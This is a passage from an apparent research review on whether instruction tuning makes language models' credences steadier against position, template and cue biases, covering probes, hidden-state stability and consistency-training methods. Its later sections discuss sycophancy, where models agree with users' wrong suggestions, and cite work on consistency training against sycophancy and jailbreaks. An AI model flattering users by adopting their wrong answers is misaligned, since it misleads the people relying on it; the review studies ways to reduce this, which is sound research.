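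### Calibration and the pull of surface features

There is strong evidence that tuning worsens the calibration of token probabilities, and fairly good evidence that it sharpens them. Neither finding shows whether tuning changes how strongly a letter, a position or an anchor biases the model, and a more biased model can even have a lower ECE.

Suppose a base model, without order effects, favours one of two options by log-odds of 0.85 and is right 70% of the time. Its position bias raises those log-odds by 0.5 when the favoured option comes first and lowers them by 0.5 when it comes second. Tuning triples the 0.85 to 2.54 without changing any answers. If tuning also removes the position bias, the model's confidence is 0.93 in either order and its ECE is 0.23. If tuning instead triples the bias to 1.5, the confidence is 0.98 when the favoured option comes first and 0.74 when it comes second.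 The ECE over an equal mix of the two orders is then lower, at 0.16, even though swapping the options changes the confidence by 24 points.

There is very little direct evidence about what preference training does to these biases. The Llama and Qwen comparisons in earlier sections mostly test it together with supervised tuning, and BiasScore rose in Mistral 7B without any RLHF. The studies that separate the two kinds of training measured confidence, calibration or hedging, not the effect of moving an option or adding an anchor. Xiao and colleagues describe preference collapse as a strong preference for one of the letters A to D regardless of correctness. This would be label bias if the model favors the same letter across questions but only overconfidence if the letter varies, and their calibration scores can't distinguish the two.

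Reward models may strengthen position bias. Fein and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were sensitive to the order of answers, both in multiple-choice questions and in free text. Under the equation for preference training, a constant reward for the first position would add a fixed amount to the pull toward it. However, they did not test whether the bias carries over to a language model trained on those rewards. Reinforcement learning can also reduce order bias when researchers design the reward to do so, but ordinary preference data isn't designed for this purpose.

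Researchers could test this directly by estimating the content term and the pull in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after DPO. If the pull grew faster than the content term, that would suggest that the preference data or the objective had added bias. If it grew more slowly, that would suggest that DPO had made the model less sensitive to position.

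## Whether internal representations become steadier

Output probabilities can't show whether a tuned model's credence has become steadier or the model has learned to cancel the effect of a surface feature before it answers. Two studies from 2026 look beyond the final answer, and they seem to disagree. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models and concluded that larger models and instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to prompt format. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues compared the hidden states of 16 models and found that larger models don't consistently represent the same fact more steadily. The two groups measured different things, and neither measured the effect of an option's letter or position.

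### Interactions among the words of a question

Qin and colleagues start from the log-odds that a model gives to the correct answer and work out which combinations of words produce them. They hide words in the question and options behind a mask token, in every possible combination, and record the log-odds each time. The interaction between two words is the part of the log-odds that appears only when both are visible:

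I(lay, eggs) = v(lay, eggs) − v(lay) − v(eggs) + v(neither)

Here v is the log-odds when the model sees only the words in brackets. If the four values are 1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the interaction is 0.6. For a larger set of words S, the same rule adds and subtracts the log-odds for every subset S′:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) v(S′)

All the interactions and the log-odds with every word masked add up exactly to the model's real output. A question with ten words needs 1,024 masked prompts. The full method also includes interactions that appear when any one of several words is visible.

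The researchers then repeat the calculation with a slightly different template. Their five templates differ in whether they use "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". They divide each interaction by the largest one for that prompt and keep those above 0.1 in either template. For each interaction they keep, they divide the size of the change between templates by the average of the interaction's two absolute values. The mean over all these interactions, questions and pairs of templates is the model's prompt sensitivity. It ranges from 0 to 2, and an interaction that changes sign always counts as 2.

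One test question was which animal does not lay eggs. Changing the template moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.624 to 0.608, a normalized change of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, a normalized change of 2.

On science exam questions, the scores ranged from 1.27 for the tuned Qwen2.5-72B to 1.75 for the base Mistral-7B. Even 1.27 is high, since a model would get that score if every important interaction shrank to 22% of its original size.

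Sensitivity usually fell with size. Among Llama-2 base models, it fell from 1.72 at 7 billion parameters to 1.51 at 70 billion, and among tuned Qwen2.5 models, from 1.68 at 0.5 billion to 1.27 at 72 billion. But it stayed between 1.62 and 1.63 in OLMo-2 from 7 to 32 billion, and it rose in the original OLMo base models from 1.63 at 1 billion to 1.70 at 7 billion. Tuning had a more uniform effect. The tuned model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 15 pairs, and the average fall across all 15 was 0.09.

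Mixtures of experts were more sensitive than dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. The tuned Qwen3-30B, a mixture of experts, scored 1.58, compared with 1.48 for the tuned Qwen3-4B. When given worked examples, Qwen3-30B also had a much larger position spread than Qwen3-32B, so its sensitivity may extend beyond punctuation.

### What the interaction measure leaves out

A constant pull has no effect on these scores. If a new template raises the log-odds by 0.5 however many words are visible, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" becomes 1.6 − 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.5, which is still 0.6. The shift cancels in the same way in every interaction with at least one word. With two options, sharpening has no effect either, because it multiplies every interaction by the same factor and the researchers then divide by the largest. The lower scores therefore suggest that the template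 has less effect on how the question's content contributes to the answer. In the notation used earlier, the scores measure changes in L, not b.

More knowledge could also lower the score without making the model any steadier. Suppose a new template adds noise of about 0.2 to every interaction in two models. In the stronger model, the largest interaction falls from 4.0 to 3.8, a relative change of 0.05. An interaction of 0.1 falls below the threshold, so its change is ignored. In the weaker model, the largest interaction is 0.5, so an interaction of 0.1 passes the threshold. If the noise takes it to −0.1, the relative change is 2. The stronger model therefore appears far less sensitive, even though the noise is the same. Comparing only questions on which two models start from similar log-odds would reduce this problem.

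Qin and colleagues also found that size, tuning and worked examples in the prompt mostly stabilise interactions among few words, while interactions among many words remain unstable. They suggest that stable simple patterns are easier to learn. Some of the difference is arithmetic, because an interaction among two words combines four outputs and one among eight words combines 256, so independent noise in the outputs affects the eight-word interaction eight times as much.

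Most importantly for the three explanations, the method calculates interactions from the model's outputs, without measuring its hidden states. These interactions reveal more than a single probability does, but they could be identical for a model whose credence ignores the template and a model that cancels the template's effect in its last layers.

In a small test on the same 15 pairs of models, Qin and colleagues measured how much the final layer's hidden states changed with the template. Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two states, was higher after tuning in only seven pairs, and the distance between the states was smaller in nine. They conclude that these measures are too coarse to capture prompt sensitivity. That may be right, since capital letters can change a hidden state without affecting the answer. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that tuning makes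 outputs steadier without consistently steadying the hidden states.

### Hidden states for the same fact

Shi and colleagues study the hidden states directly. Their test contains 2,592 facts, such as a person's native language, and 1,819 mathematical problems. They measure what they call latent state stability as follows:

1. Ask about each fact in its original form, then in versions that change the phrasing, format, surrounding context or language.
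2. Record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Do this for the final quarter of the layers, and use a linear map to make the layers comparable.
3. Average the states for each type of change.
4. Using other facts, find the shift, rotation and rescaling that best undo the effect of that type of change. Apply them to the fact under test.
5. Measure how far the corrected state still is from the original one, and divide by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind.
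6. Take the median over the types of change and average it over the layers. If the result is D, the stability is 1/(1 + D).

A stability of 1 means the fact's representation returns exactly to its original place, and 0.5 means it has moved as far as the typical distance between the representations of two facts.

A second measure, knowledge topology stability, tests whether facts keep the same arrangement. It ranks all pairs of facts of one kind by the distance between their states, then correlates the rankings from two versions of the questions. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

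The table gives the results for facts, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Family and sizes in billions | Accuracy (%) | State stability | Topology stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 3, 7, 14, 32 | 76.6, 81.4, 82.5, 86.6 | 0.355, 0.407, 0.445, 0.394 | 0.795, 0.848, 0.847, 0.828 |
| OLMo-2: 1, 7, 13, 32 | 59.9, 83.2, 86.5, 90.3 | 0.302, 0.455, 0.562, 0.440 | 0.813, 0.866, 0.904, 0.856 |
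| Gemma-3: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 65.3, 80.1, 80.7, 80.8 | 0.486, 0.559, 0.519, 0.586 | 0.815, 0.894, 0.862, 0.892 |
| Llama 3: 1, 3, 8, 70 | 63.0, 77.9, 71.9, 78.5 | 0.427, 0.546, 0.576, 0.638 | 0.857, 0.887, 0.900, 0.923 |

From 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 became more accurate while both kinds of stability fell. OLMo-2 did the same from 13 to 32 billion. In Llama 3, both kinds of stability rose with every increase in size, even though accuracy dropped between 3 and 8 billion. Stability tends to improve with size, but Shi and colleagues are right that it doesn't do so consistently. In all four families, the smallest model has the lowest state stability, and state stability rises in nine of the 12 increases in size.

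A model can have more stable internal states than another and still be much less accurate. On the mathematical problems, Gemma-3-1B had a state stability of 0.684 but got only 2.2% right, while Qwen2.5-32B had a state stability of 0.565 and got 75.6% right. The researchers record the state on these problems before the model writes out its solution, so the state may be a poor indicator of how confident the model will be in its final answer.

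### How much weight the drop can bear

State stability depends on both how far each fact drifts and how far apart a model places different facts. If the larger Qwen2.5 model stored facts about 19% closer together, its stability would fall from 0.445 to roughly 0.394 with no extra drift. Model rankings also depend on how stability is calculated. Their correlation with the original ranking is only 0.23 without dividing by the distance between facts, 0.60 when using only the final layer, and 0.47 when using the raw hidden states.

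Topology stability is less sensitive to those changes. Its rankings correlate with the originals at 0.98 and 0.89 under the last two, and it also fell in the largest Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models. The drop is therefore unlikely to come only from how the researchers scaled the distances.

Within a model, state stability partly predicts behaviour. Shi and colleagues took facts that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form and tested them with a type of change they had not used to calculate stability. The model got 83.8% of the high-stability facts right and 66.3% of the low-stability ones. But the output already contains much of this information. A predictor of such failures that used only output features scored 0.715 for this model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding state stability raised the score to 0.717, and adding both measures raised it to 0.733.

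The researchers also tested whether the late states affect answers by replacing the state at the last token of a reworded question with the state from the original question. In the final quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the replacement came from a different fact of the same kind. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the network, the figures were 38% and 36%. The late states clearly matter, but the model is about to convert them into its next token, so replacing them is close to replacing the answer. The measure may partly reflect which word the model is about to produce, rather than how confident it is that the word is right.

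### Why the two results can both be true

Step four matters most for prompt-induced bias. Suppose three facts have positions 1, 2 and 4 on a line, and a new format moves them to 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The correction subtracts 0.5 from each, which leaves no drift, so all three get a stability of 1. It would therefore hide the effect of a feature that moved every fact in the same direction by the same amount, and a prompt-induced bias is by definition a shift in the same direction across many questions.

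The correction removed 93.2 to 95.8% of the squared drift in the hidden states, so state stability measures only what remains. Most of the removed drift may be harmless, such as a record of the prompt's language. But it could also include a bias towards option A, and the published scores wouldn't show whether that bias shrinks in larger models.

Both studies therefore leave out any shift that a prompt change causes equally across all questions or facts. One subtracts it when calculating interactions, and the other removes it by correcting for shared shifts. They measure only how a change of prompt affects some questions or facts differently from others. The studies also make different changes to the prompt. Translating a question is a much larger change than doubling a colon, and a model could easily improve at handling one but not the other.

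The two studies disagree less on the models they have in common. Qwen2.5 improved on both measures between 3 and 14 billion parameters: its prompt sensitivity fell from 1.61 to 1.45, and its state stability rose from 0.355 to 0.445. At 32 billion, sensitivity fell slightly further to 1.43, but stability dropped. OLMo-2 improved on both measures from 1 to 7 billion parameters. After that, its sensitivity hardly changed, while its stability rose and then fell. Across all eight models, however, the two rankings are almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.10), so one measure can't be used in place of the other. The studies may also have used different versions of some models.

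Shi and colleagues' study contains little evidence about tuning. The closest comparison, in an appendix with 43 more models, is between the base Gemma 7B and the tuned Gemma 1.1 7B. The tuned model had higher state stability (0.673 compared with 0.611) but lower topology stability (0.793 compared with 0.864).

### Graded belief stability before and after tuning

The stability measure of Dies and colleagues allows a direct comparison of base and tuned models. They applied it to 12 pairs of models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

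The researchers train a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. The third class contains statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A model counts as believing a statement if the probe gives "true" the highest probability of the three classes. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes. To test a belief P alongside another statement x that the model doesn't reject, the researchers give the model the sentence "Given x, P." and apply a second probe to its hidden states. The stability of P is the share of these sentences in which its probability stays above t. If t is 0.45 and the probability of P alongside four other statements is 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, its stability is 0.75.

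The stability measure comes from the theory of rational belief, but it can also show whether irrelevant text in a prompt affects a probe's reading. Most pairs of statements about cities concern two unrelated places. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change anyone's credence that Oslo is in Norway, so if the probe's reading for the Oslo statement falls when the Surat statement is added, irrelevant text has affected it. Median stability across models was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines.

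A statement's probability usually explains less than half of the variation in its stability, and some of the rest seems to come from the statements themselves. After the researchers removed the part that probability explained, 99% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31 depending on the subject. Different models thus tend to have fragile beliefs about the same statements. However, the models were all tested on the same statements with the same type of probe, so awkward wording could produce some of this agreement.

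Stability did not vary consistently with the number of parameters or layers. It was more clearly related to instruction tuning. For statements that both the base and tuned versions of a model treated as true, average stability was higher in the tuned version in 28 of 36 comparisons.

This is the most direct evidence that tuning makes internal estimates steadier, but two features of the measure weaken it. First, each model has its own threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.60 would cut the stability from 0.75 to 0.50 without changing any of the probabilities. A tuned model could therefore look steadier because its least certain belief has a lower probability. Second, the comparison doesn't match the base and tuned models on the statement's initial probability. If tuning raised the probe's reading from 0.80 to 0.95, the reading would have further to fall before it crossed the threshold,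 so the credence would be more extreme but not necessarily more resilient. The researchers matched statements on probability when they tested how much a model moved under conversational challenge, and a similar match between base and tuned models would be valuable.

### Unfamiliar statements as context

The earlier paper *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the familiarity of the surrounding statements matters, using 21 models and the same three subjects. Some of the statements were about fictional things that a model has probably met in training, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others were about synthetic things whose names the researchers generated to be new.

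In the behavioural version, they put 100 such statements before a real one and asked the model whether the real one was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when the model accepted a true statement without this context but not with it. If a model accepted 300 true statements and then retracted 160 of them, its retraction rate would be 0.53. Synthetic statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones, and retraction rates were often above 0.5.

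Losing half of a model's true beliefs after it reads about imaginary cities is a serious failure if its credences moved. But a list of 100 nonsensical claims may also suggest to the model that the usual standard of truth doesn't apply. "True" was also always option a, so a context that shifted the model's preference towards b or c would count as a retraction. A control used true statements from the other subjects as the context, which helps to separate the effect of the content from that of a long list.

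In the internal version of the experiment, the researchers relabel the fictional or synthetic statements as true, retrain the probe and count how many real truths it no longer classifies as true. They add nothing to the prompt, and the hidden states don't change. The result depends on how the model arranges these statements relative to real truths and falsehoods. It can show that synthetic statements disrupt the probe's boundary more than fictional ones do, but not that adding them to a prompt changes any of the model's internal estimates.

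Familiarity in this study also refers to the inserted statements, not the facts the model has to judge. Larger models might have steady representations of more facts because those facts appeared more often in their training data, but testing this would require a different experiment that varies the familiarity of the judged fact while keeping the context fixed.

### Why a truth probe need not reveal a credence

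A probe learns to predict the labels that researchers give it. Suppose that 90% of the statements that produce a certain pattern in a model's hidden states are true. A well-calibrated probe will give each of these statements a probability of 0.90. This is a sound estimate for a researcher who can read the hidden states, but the model may never use the pattern when it answers, or may use it only when asked to check a fact. Dies and colleagues make a similar point about their own probes in the 2026 study. Calibration measures how well the probe's output matches the labels, so it doesn't show that the output equals a credence inside the model.

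If a model had one clear internal credence, different probes should give roughly the same results. In that study, a second type of probe, a support vector machine, largely reproduced the main results, but a third type, which uses only the difference between the average states for each class, reproduced them less well. The best layer to probe also differed between probes. For Llama-3.1-70B on statements about cities, it was layer 76 of 80 for the support vector machine and layer 36 for the third probe.

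Probe readings can have order effects of their own. As a check, the researchers estimated the probability of P given x from sentences of the form "x and P". When they trained a new probe on "P and x" instead, both the probabilities and the stability scores changed, although the two sentences mean the same thing. An order effect in a probe reading could equally come from the model's credence or from the way the model encodes word order.

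Credences should also obey the rules of probability, at least approximately. Dies and colleagues tested this using a version of the rules that allows for statements that are neither true nor false. At most 0.21% of the pairs in any model and subject were exactly consistent, but most were close. For the median model, making the probabilities consistent required a typical adjustment of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. It is encouraging that the readings behave somewhat like probabilities, but after calibration, so would many quantities that aren't credences.

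We still lack evidence that the quantity a probe reads helps to cause the answer. Shi and colleagues replaced a whole hidden state, which changes everything the state contains. A more specific test would be to alter only the direction that the probe reads and check whether the answer's log-odds move by the expected amount. The conversational challenges provide weaker evidence because they show only that stability and behaviour are associated, and in the base models that association was close to zero. This may be because base models are bad at following a conversation, but whatever the reason, a probe could be a better guide to a tuned model's answers than to its base version's. A fall in the probe's sensitivity after tuning would then be hard to interpret.

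### A decisive internal test

A decisive test would change the prompt features that cause the biases, such as the position of an option or a number on a slot machine. It would then compare the shift in a probe's estimate with the shift in the output, in matched base and tuned models.

If researchers train the probe on questions with every possible option order, it may learn to ignore position and will then give a steady estimate whatever the model does. It is safer to train the probe on plain statements without option lists and then apply it to the lists. The analysis also has to keep shifts that all questions share, because a constant pull would appear there.

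Internal readings from two models also have no common scale, but we can measure them against the genuine clue from the earlier example, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds of the right answer. Suppose that moving that answer to the top of the list adds 0.5 in the base model. The table shows, with invented values, what we might see after tuning if sharpening happens only at the output, which is a simplification.

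| | Internal shift, position | Internal shift, clue | Output shift, position | Output shift, clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Steadier credence | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Trained insensitivity | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Sharpening | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Unlike the output columns alone, the first column can distinguish a steadier credence from trained insensitivity, provided that the probe measures something the model uses. Researchers could check this by pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction in both versions of the model and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

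Researchers could also look for the correction. With trained insensitivity, position should affect the estimate at some layer but not the later output. Researchers could then disable the connections between those two points, one group at a time, using methods like those Owusu and colleagues used to find anchoring circuits. If the bias returns while the effect of the clue stays the same, training has added a correction on top of a credence that still moves. If position never affects the estimate at any layer and no such intervention restores the bias, a steadier credence becomes the better explanation. A correction in the very first layers would be the hardest to classify, because position would then never reach anything that could properly be called a credence.

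## Training models to ignore surface features

In the studies discussed so far, any drop in sensitivity to surface features was a by-product of training for something else. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to ignore these features. Because we know what that training rewarded, we can more easily ask whether it made the model's credence more stable or only its output.

### Varied wording during fine-tuning

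*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compares the main methods on the same data. Sadrieh fine-tuned four base models (Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B) on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. Each dataset came with several templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for the question and its options.

The simplest method trains on every example in several templates and leaves the objective alone. PPCL, a consistency method, adds a penalty when two templates produce different output distributions p and q:

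JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with one template and 0.6 with another, the penalty is 0.063. The penalty is zero whenever the two probabilities match, even if both are wrong, so the model still needs the ordinary loss to learn the right answer.

CoIN, a contrastive method, works on hidden states instead. Its extra loss is

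−ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states for one example in two templates, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different example's hidden state, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the hidden states for the same example become more similar across templates and those for different examples become less similar.

Sadrieh's own method, Prompt-TIES, changes how training combines the gradients from different templates. Each template produces a gradient, which determines the direction and size of the next adjustment to each parameter. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. Prompt-TIES drops the smallest fifth of each template's values, finds the direction with the greater total push for each parameter, and averages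 only the values that point that way. If three templates push a parameter by 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the plain average is 0.2, while Prompt-TIES uses 0.45.

The main measure was how much a model's score on one question varied between templates, excluding questions it failed in all of them. Prompt-TIES and a variant that drops values at random roughly halved this variance in the two small models. They had no such advantage in the 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Plain mixing of templates usually gave the best accuracy.

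Sharpening can't explain the drop in variance, because the models always generated their most probable token. Extra knowledge is an unlikely explanation for Llama3.2-1B, because the versions with lower variance were less accurate. But most of this sensitivity to templates wasn't bias in the sense used here, because on average 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst templates depended on the pairing of question and template, not on one template being better across questions.

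The two methods with extra objectives did worse than expected from their designs. On the Llama models, PPCL made outputs agree across templates on the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. It gave the best results of any method on Llama3.1-8B but did worse than training on a single template on both Qwen models. CoIN aligned the hidden states after the model had seen the answer, but not at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering. Sadrieh then moved the objective to that point in the two small models. The gap in similarity between paraphrases and unrelated questions rose to 0.61 in both models, from 0.21 in one and 0.08 in the other, but neither accuracy nor robustness improved. Similar hidden states therefore don't prove that a model's credence is steady.

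### Fine-tuning on one instruction

Varied wording in training may not be necessary. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. All 10,000 training examples in a run used the same instruction, either a short one or one with a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested the models on ten paraphrases that had not appeared in training. For each query, the model ranked 100 passages by the log-odds of "Relevant" against "Irrelevant". Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of a ranking score, which ranges from 0 to 1, across the paraphrases.

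| Model | Sensitivity before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction | Average score before | After, short | After, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger models were already much less sensitive to surface features. Fine-tuning cut sensitivity by 54 to 71% in the two smaller models, and the reductions were statistically reliable with both the short and the detailed instruction. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither change was statistically reliable, with 95% intervals of −0.0151 to 0.0032 for the short instruction and −0.0073 to 0.0166 for the detailed one.

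At 8 billion parameters, however, the two instructions differed reliably. The detailed instruction left sensitivity 0.0103 higher than the short one did (0.0021 to 0.0173), and the direction was the same in all three training runs. A third instruction, also stricter than the short one, gave almost the same difference. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, but its interval included zero, and Mistral-7B showed no such pattern.

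The results for individual paraphrases hint at the cause. After training on the detailed instruction, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.702 to 0.690 with a terse paraphrase but rose from 0.719 to 0.745 with a long one. The model may have come to rely on fuller wording. The training instructions differed in both length and strictness, so Choi is right not to attribute the result to one property.

A constant preference for "Relevant" can't affect these scores, because adding the same amount to every passage's log-odds leaves the ranking unchanged. Sharpening doesn't change the ranking either, so the smaller models' greater steadiness must come from a change in how they compare passages. Training didn't directly reward them for ignoring the wording, since the wording never varied. The large gains in average score suggest that much of the steadiness came from better judgment of relevance.

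The model may instead have learned to judge relevance whenever it sees a query and a passage, whatever the instruction. All ten paraphrases call for the same judgment, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Swapping the meanings of the two labels in the instruction could, because a model that ignored the instruction would get the answers backwards.

### Free generation and forced choice

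Choi also tested Qwen3-8B on a product-search task with two ways of reading its answers. In free generation, the model writes a few tokens, always choosing the most probable next one, and Choi reads the label from that text. In forced choice, Choi takes the label with the higher total probability. The table gives sensitivity across ten instructions.

| | Before | Trained on the first instruction | Trained on the tenth |
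|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

The free-generation results suggest that training made the model more sensitive, but the forced-choice results don't. Accuracy was similar under both methods, and 99.8% of the generated answers were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the disagreement. One possible cause is that free generation picks one token at a time, while forced choice compares the probabilities of whole labels. For example, "Relevant" might be a single token with a probability of 0.47, while "Irrelevant" begins with a token at 0.50 and ends with one at 0.90. Free generation would write "Irrelevant" because its first token is more likely, but forced choice would pick "Relevant" because the whole word "Irrelevant" has a probability of only 0.45.

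I wouldn't rely much on the size of these differences. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this task, and the accuracies look like fractions of 600, so a change of 0.005 would be three questions. The ten instructions also included the one used in training, on which each model did best. Without it, the spread of the average accuracies under free generation falls from 0.0125 to 0.0084 after training on the first instruction, but still rises from 0.0124 to 0.0149 after training on the tenth. Even so, a conclusion about robustness can depend on how researchers read the model's answer. Sadrieh likewise found smaller gaps between the best and worst templates when models only had to rank given answers.

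### Training a judge on both orders

Option order is easier to train against than wording, because researchers can present the same two options in both orders. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Writing-Zero* for a model that judges creative writing. The judge reads two responses, writes a critique and scores each response out of 10. The examples for its initial training came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. To counter this, the researchers kept only pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for giving the better response the higher score.

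Because the training data contained both orders, a judge without position bias should favour the first response half the time. Reinforcement learning brought the average share to about 50%, but it still varied between batches, the groups of examples used for each update. Jia and colleagues therefore reweighted the correct judgments. If the judge favours the first response in 60 of a batch's 100 comparisons, correct judgments that favour the first response get a weight of 0.8 and those that favour the second get 1.2.

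As with the skew score discussed earlier, opposite order preferences can cancel out in an average, so a judge that picks the response shown first 50% of the time may still be affected by order. Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs of responses in both orders. The first judge picks the same response in both orders on every pair. The second is consistent on only 60 pairs. It picks whichever response comes first on 20 of the others and whichever comes second on the remaining 20. Both judges pick the response shown first in 100 of 200 comparisons, but the second judge changes its choice with the order on 40% of the pairs.

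The batch correction doesn't directly remove this problem, because it counts how often each position wins without comparing the two verdicts on a pair. The contradictory judge would still pass if its opposite errors balanced out in every batch, and a judge unaffected by order could produce uneven counts if the two versions of a pair landed in different batches. The reward for accuracy helps because a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong about one of the two versions.

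Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, reward a model for answering consistently when the options are reordered. The model answers each question several times with the options in each of several orders. Each answer gains or loses one point depending on whether it is correct, and another depending on whether it matches the most common choice across all the orders. When the model compares two responses, the second point depends instead on whether its verdicts in the two orders match. On MT-Bench, which consists of such comparisons, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave the same verdict in both orders on 25.2% of pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers raised this to 80.6%, and the new method raised it to 88.0%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.4%, 90.6% and 91.6%. Most of the improvement came without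 an explicit reward for consistency, and the larger model gained less from adding one.

Shuffling the options in training data may do little on its own to reduce a model's sensitivity to their order. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied models that choose from a list in one step and found that reshuffling the list on every pass through the training data barely helped. The correct answers were already spread evenly across positions, so the baseline had no positional pattern to unlearn.

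Their most successful method, tree attention, makes the model read each option using the question but not the other options, and treats all options as being in the same position. The scores therefore can't depend on order. Adding tree attention to a finished model lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while training with it from the start did not lower accuracy on average. For this one feature, the model can't be making a hidden correction, because there is no bias to correct. The drawback is that the model can't compare options while reading them, which presumably makes an option like "none of the above" hard to judge.

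### Same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training extends the idea to text that hints at an answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, first ask the model a plain question and record its response y. They then add a misleading cue to the question and fine-tune the model to give y anyway, with the loss

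−ln p(y | question with cue)

In the Gandhi example, if the model reasons that the answer is 78 when asked the plain question, training would reward the same reasoning after a user says "I think it's 72". The method doesn't need known correct answers, so it also copies the model's mistakes. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes, citing work by Africa and Mani, that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

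Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore only one kind of cue, users' suggestions. On new tasks, the rate at which it gave a wrong suggested answer, minus the rate at which it gave that answer without the suggestion, fell from 23% to 3%. Average bias across eight other types fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for a control trained on the model's own answers to prompts without cues. But position bias, measured by how often swapping two responses changed the model's verdict, fell only from 51% to 49%, and the control did just as well. They suggest that position bias is harder to reduce because there is no text for the model to learn to ignore. The result is what we would expect if training had taught the model to discount certain kinds of sentence.

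In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a training method that penalises the squared distance between the model's hidden states after a cue and the original model's hidden states without it. If it worked perfectly, the cue would have no effect on those states, which comes close to a steadier credence. On Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions about as much as training on outputs did.

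### Unfamiliar changes and real evidence

Two of the tests described earlier matter most here: whether a bias returns when the model sees a surface change it wasn't trained on, and whether the model still responds to real evidence. Sadrieh, Choi, Chua and colleagues, and Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran forms of the first test. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the second in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran versions of both in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*.

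Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained with letters and order changing together, then changed each alone. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's consistency after training.

| Benchmark | Both change | Only letters change | Only order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| JudgeBench | 58.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 92.9% | 95.6% | 91.9% |

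Consistency mostly held up, but on PreferenceBench it fell by more than 20 points when only one feature changed, regardless of which one. Without the original model's scores on these single-feature changes, we can't tell how much of the improvement transferred to them.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin give a clearer answer for cues. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods. Two were the output and activation methods above, a third matched the model's attention patterns, and a fourth used reinforcement learning to make the suggested letter equally common with and without the cue. The cue always came before the question in training. All four methods made the models follow the cue less, but the reduction was usually smaller when the same cue came after the answer options. When cues were matched for their original strength, the activation method removed 82% of Llama's cue following for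 cues before the options and 17% for cues after them. The main exception was Llama trained with reinforcement learning, which kept much more of the reduction when the cue came after the options.

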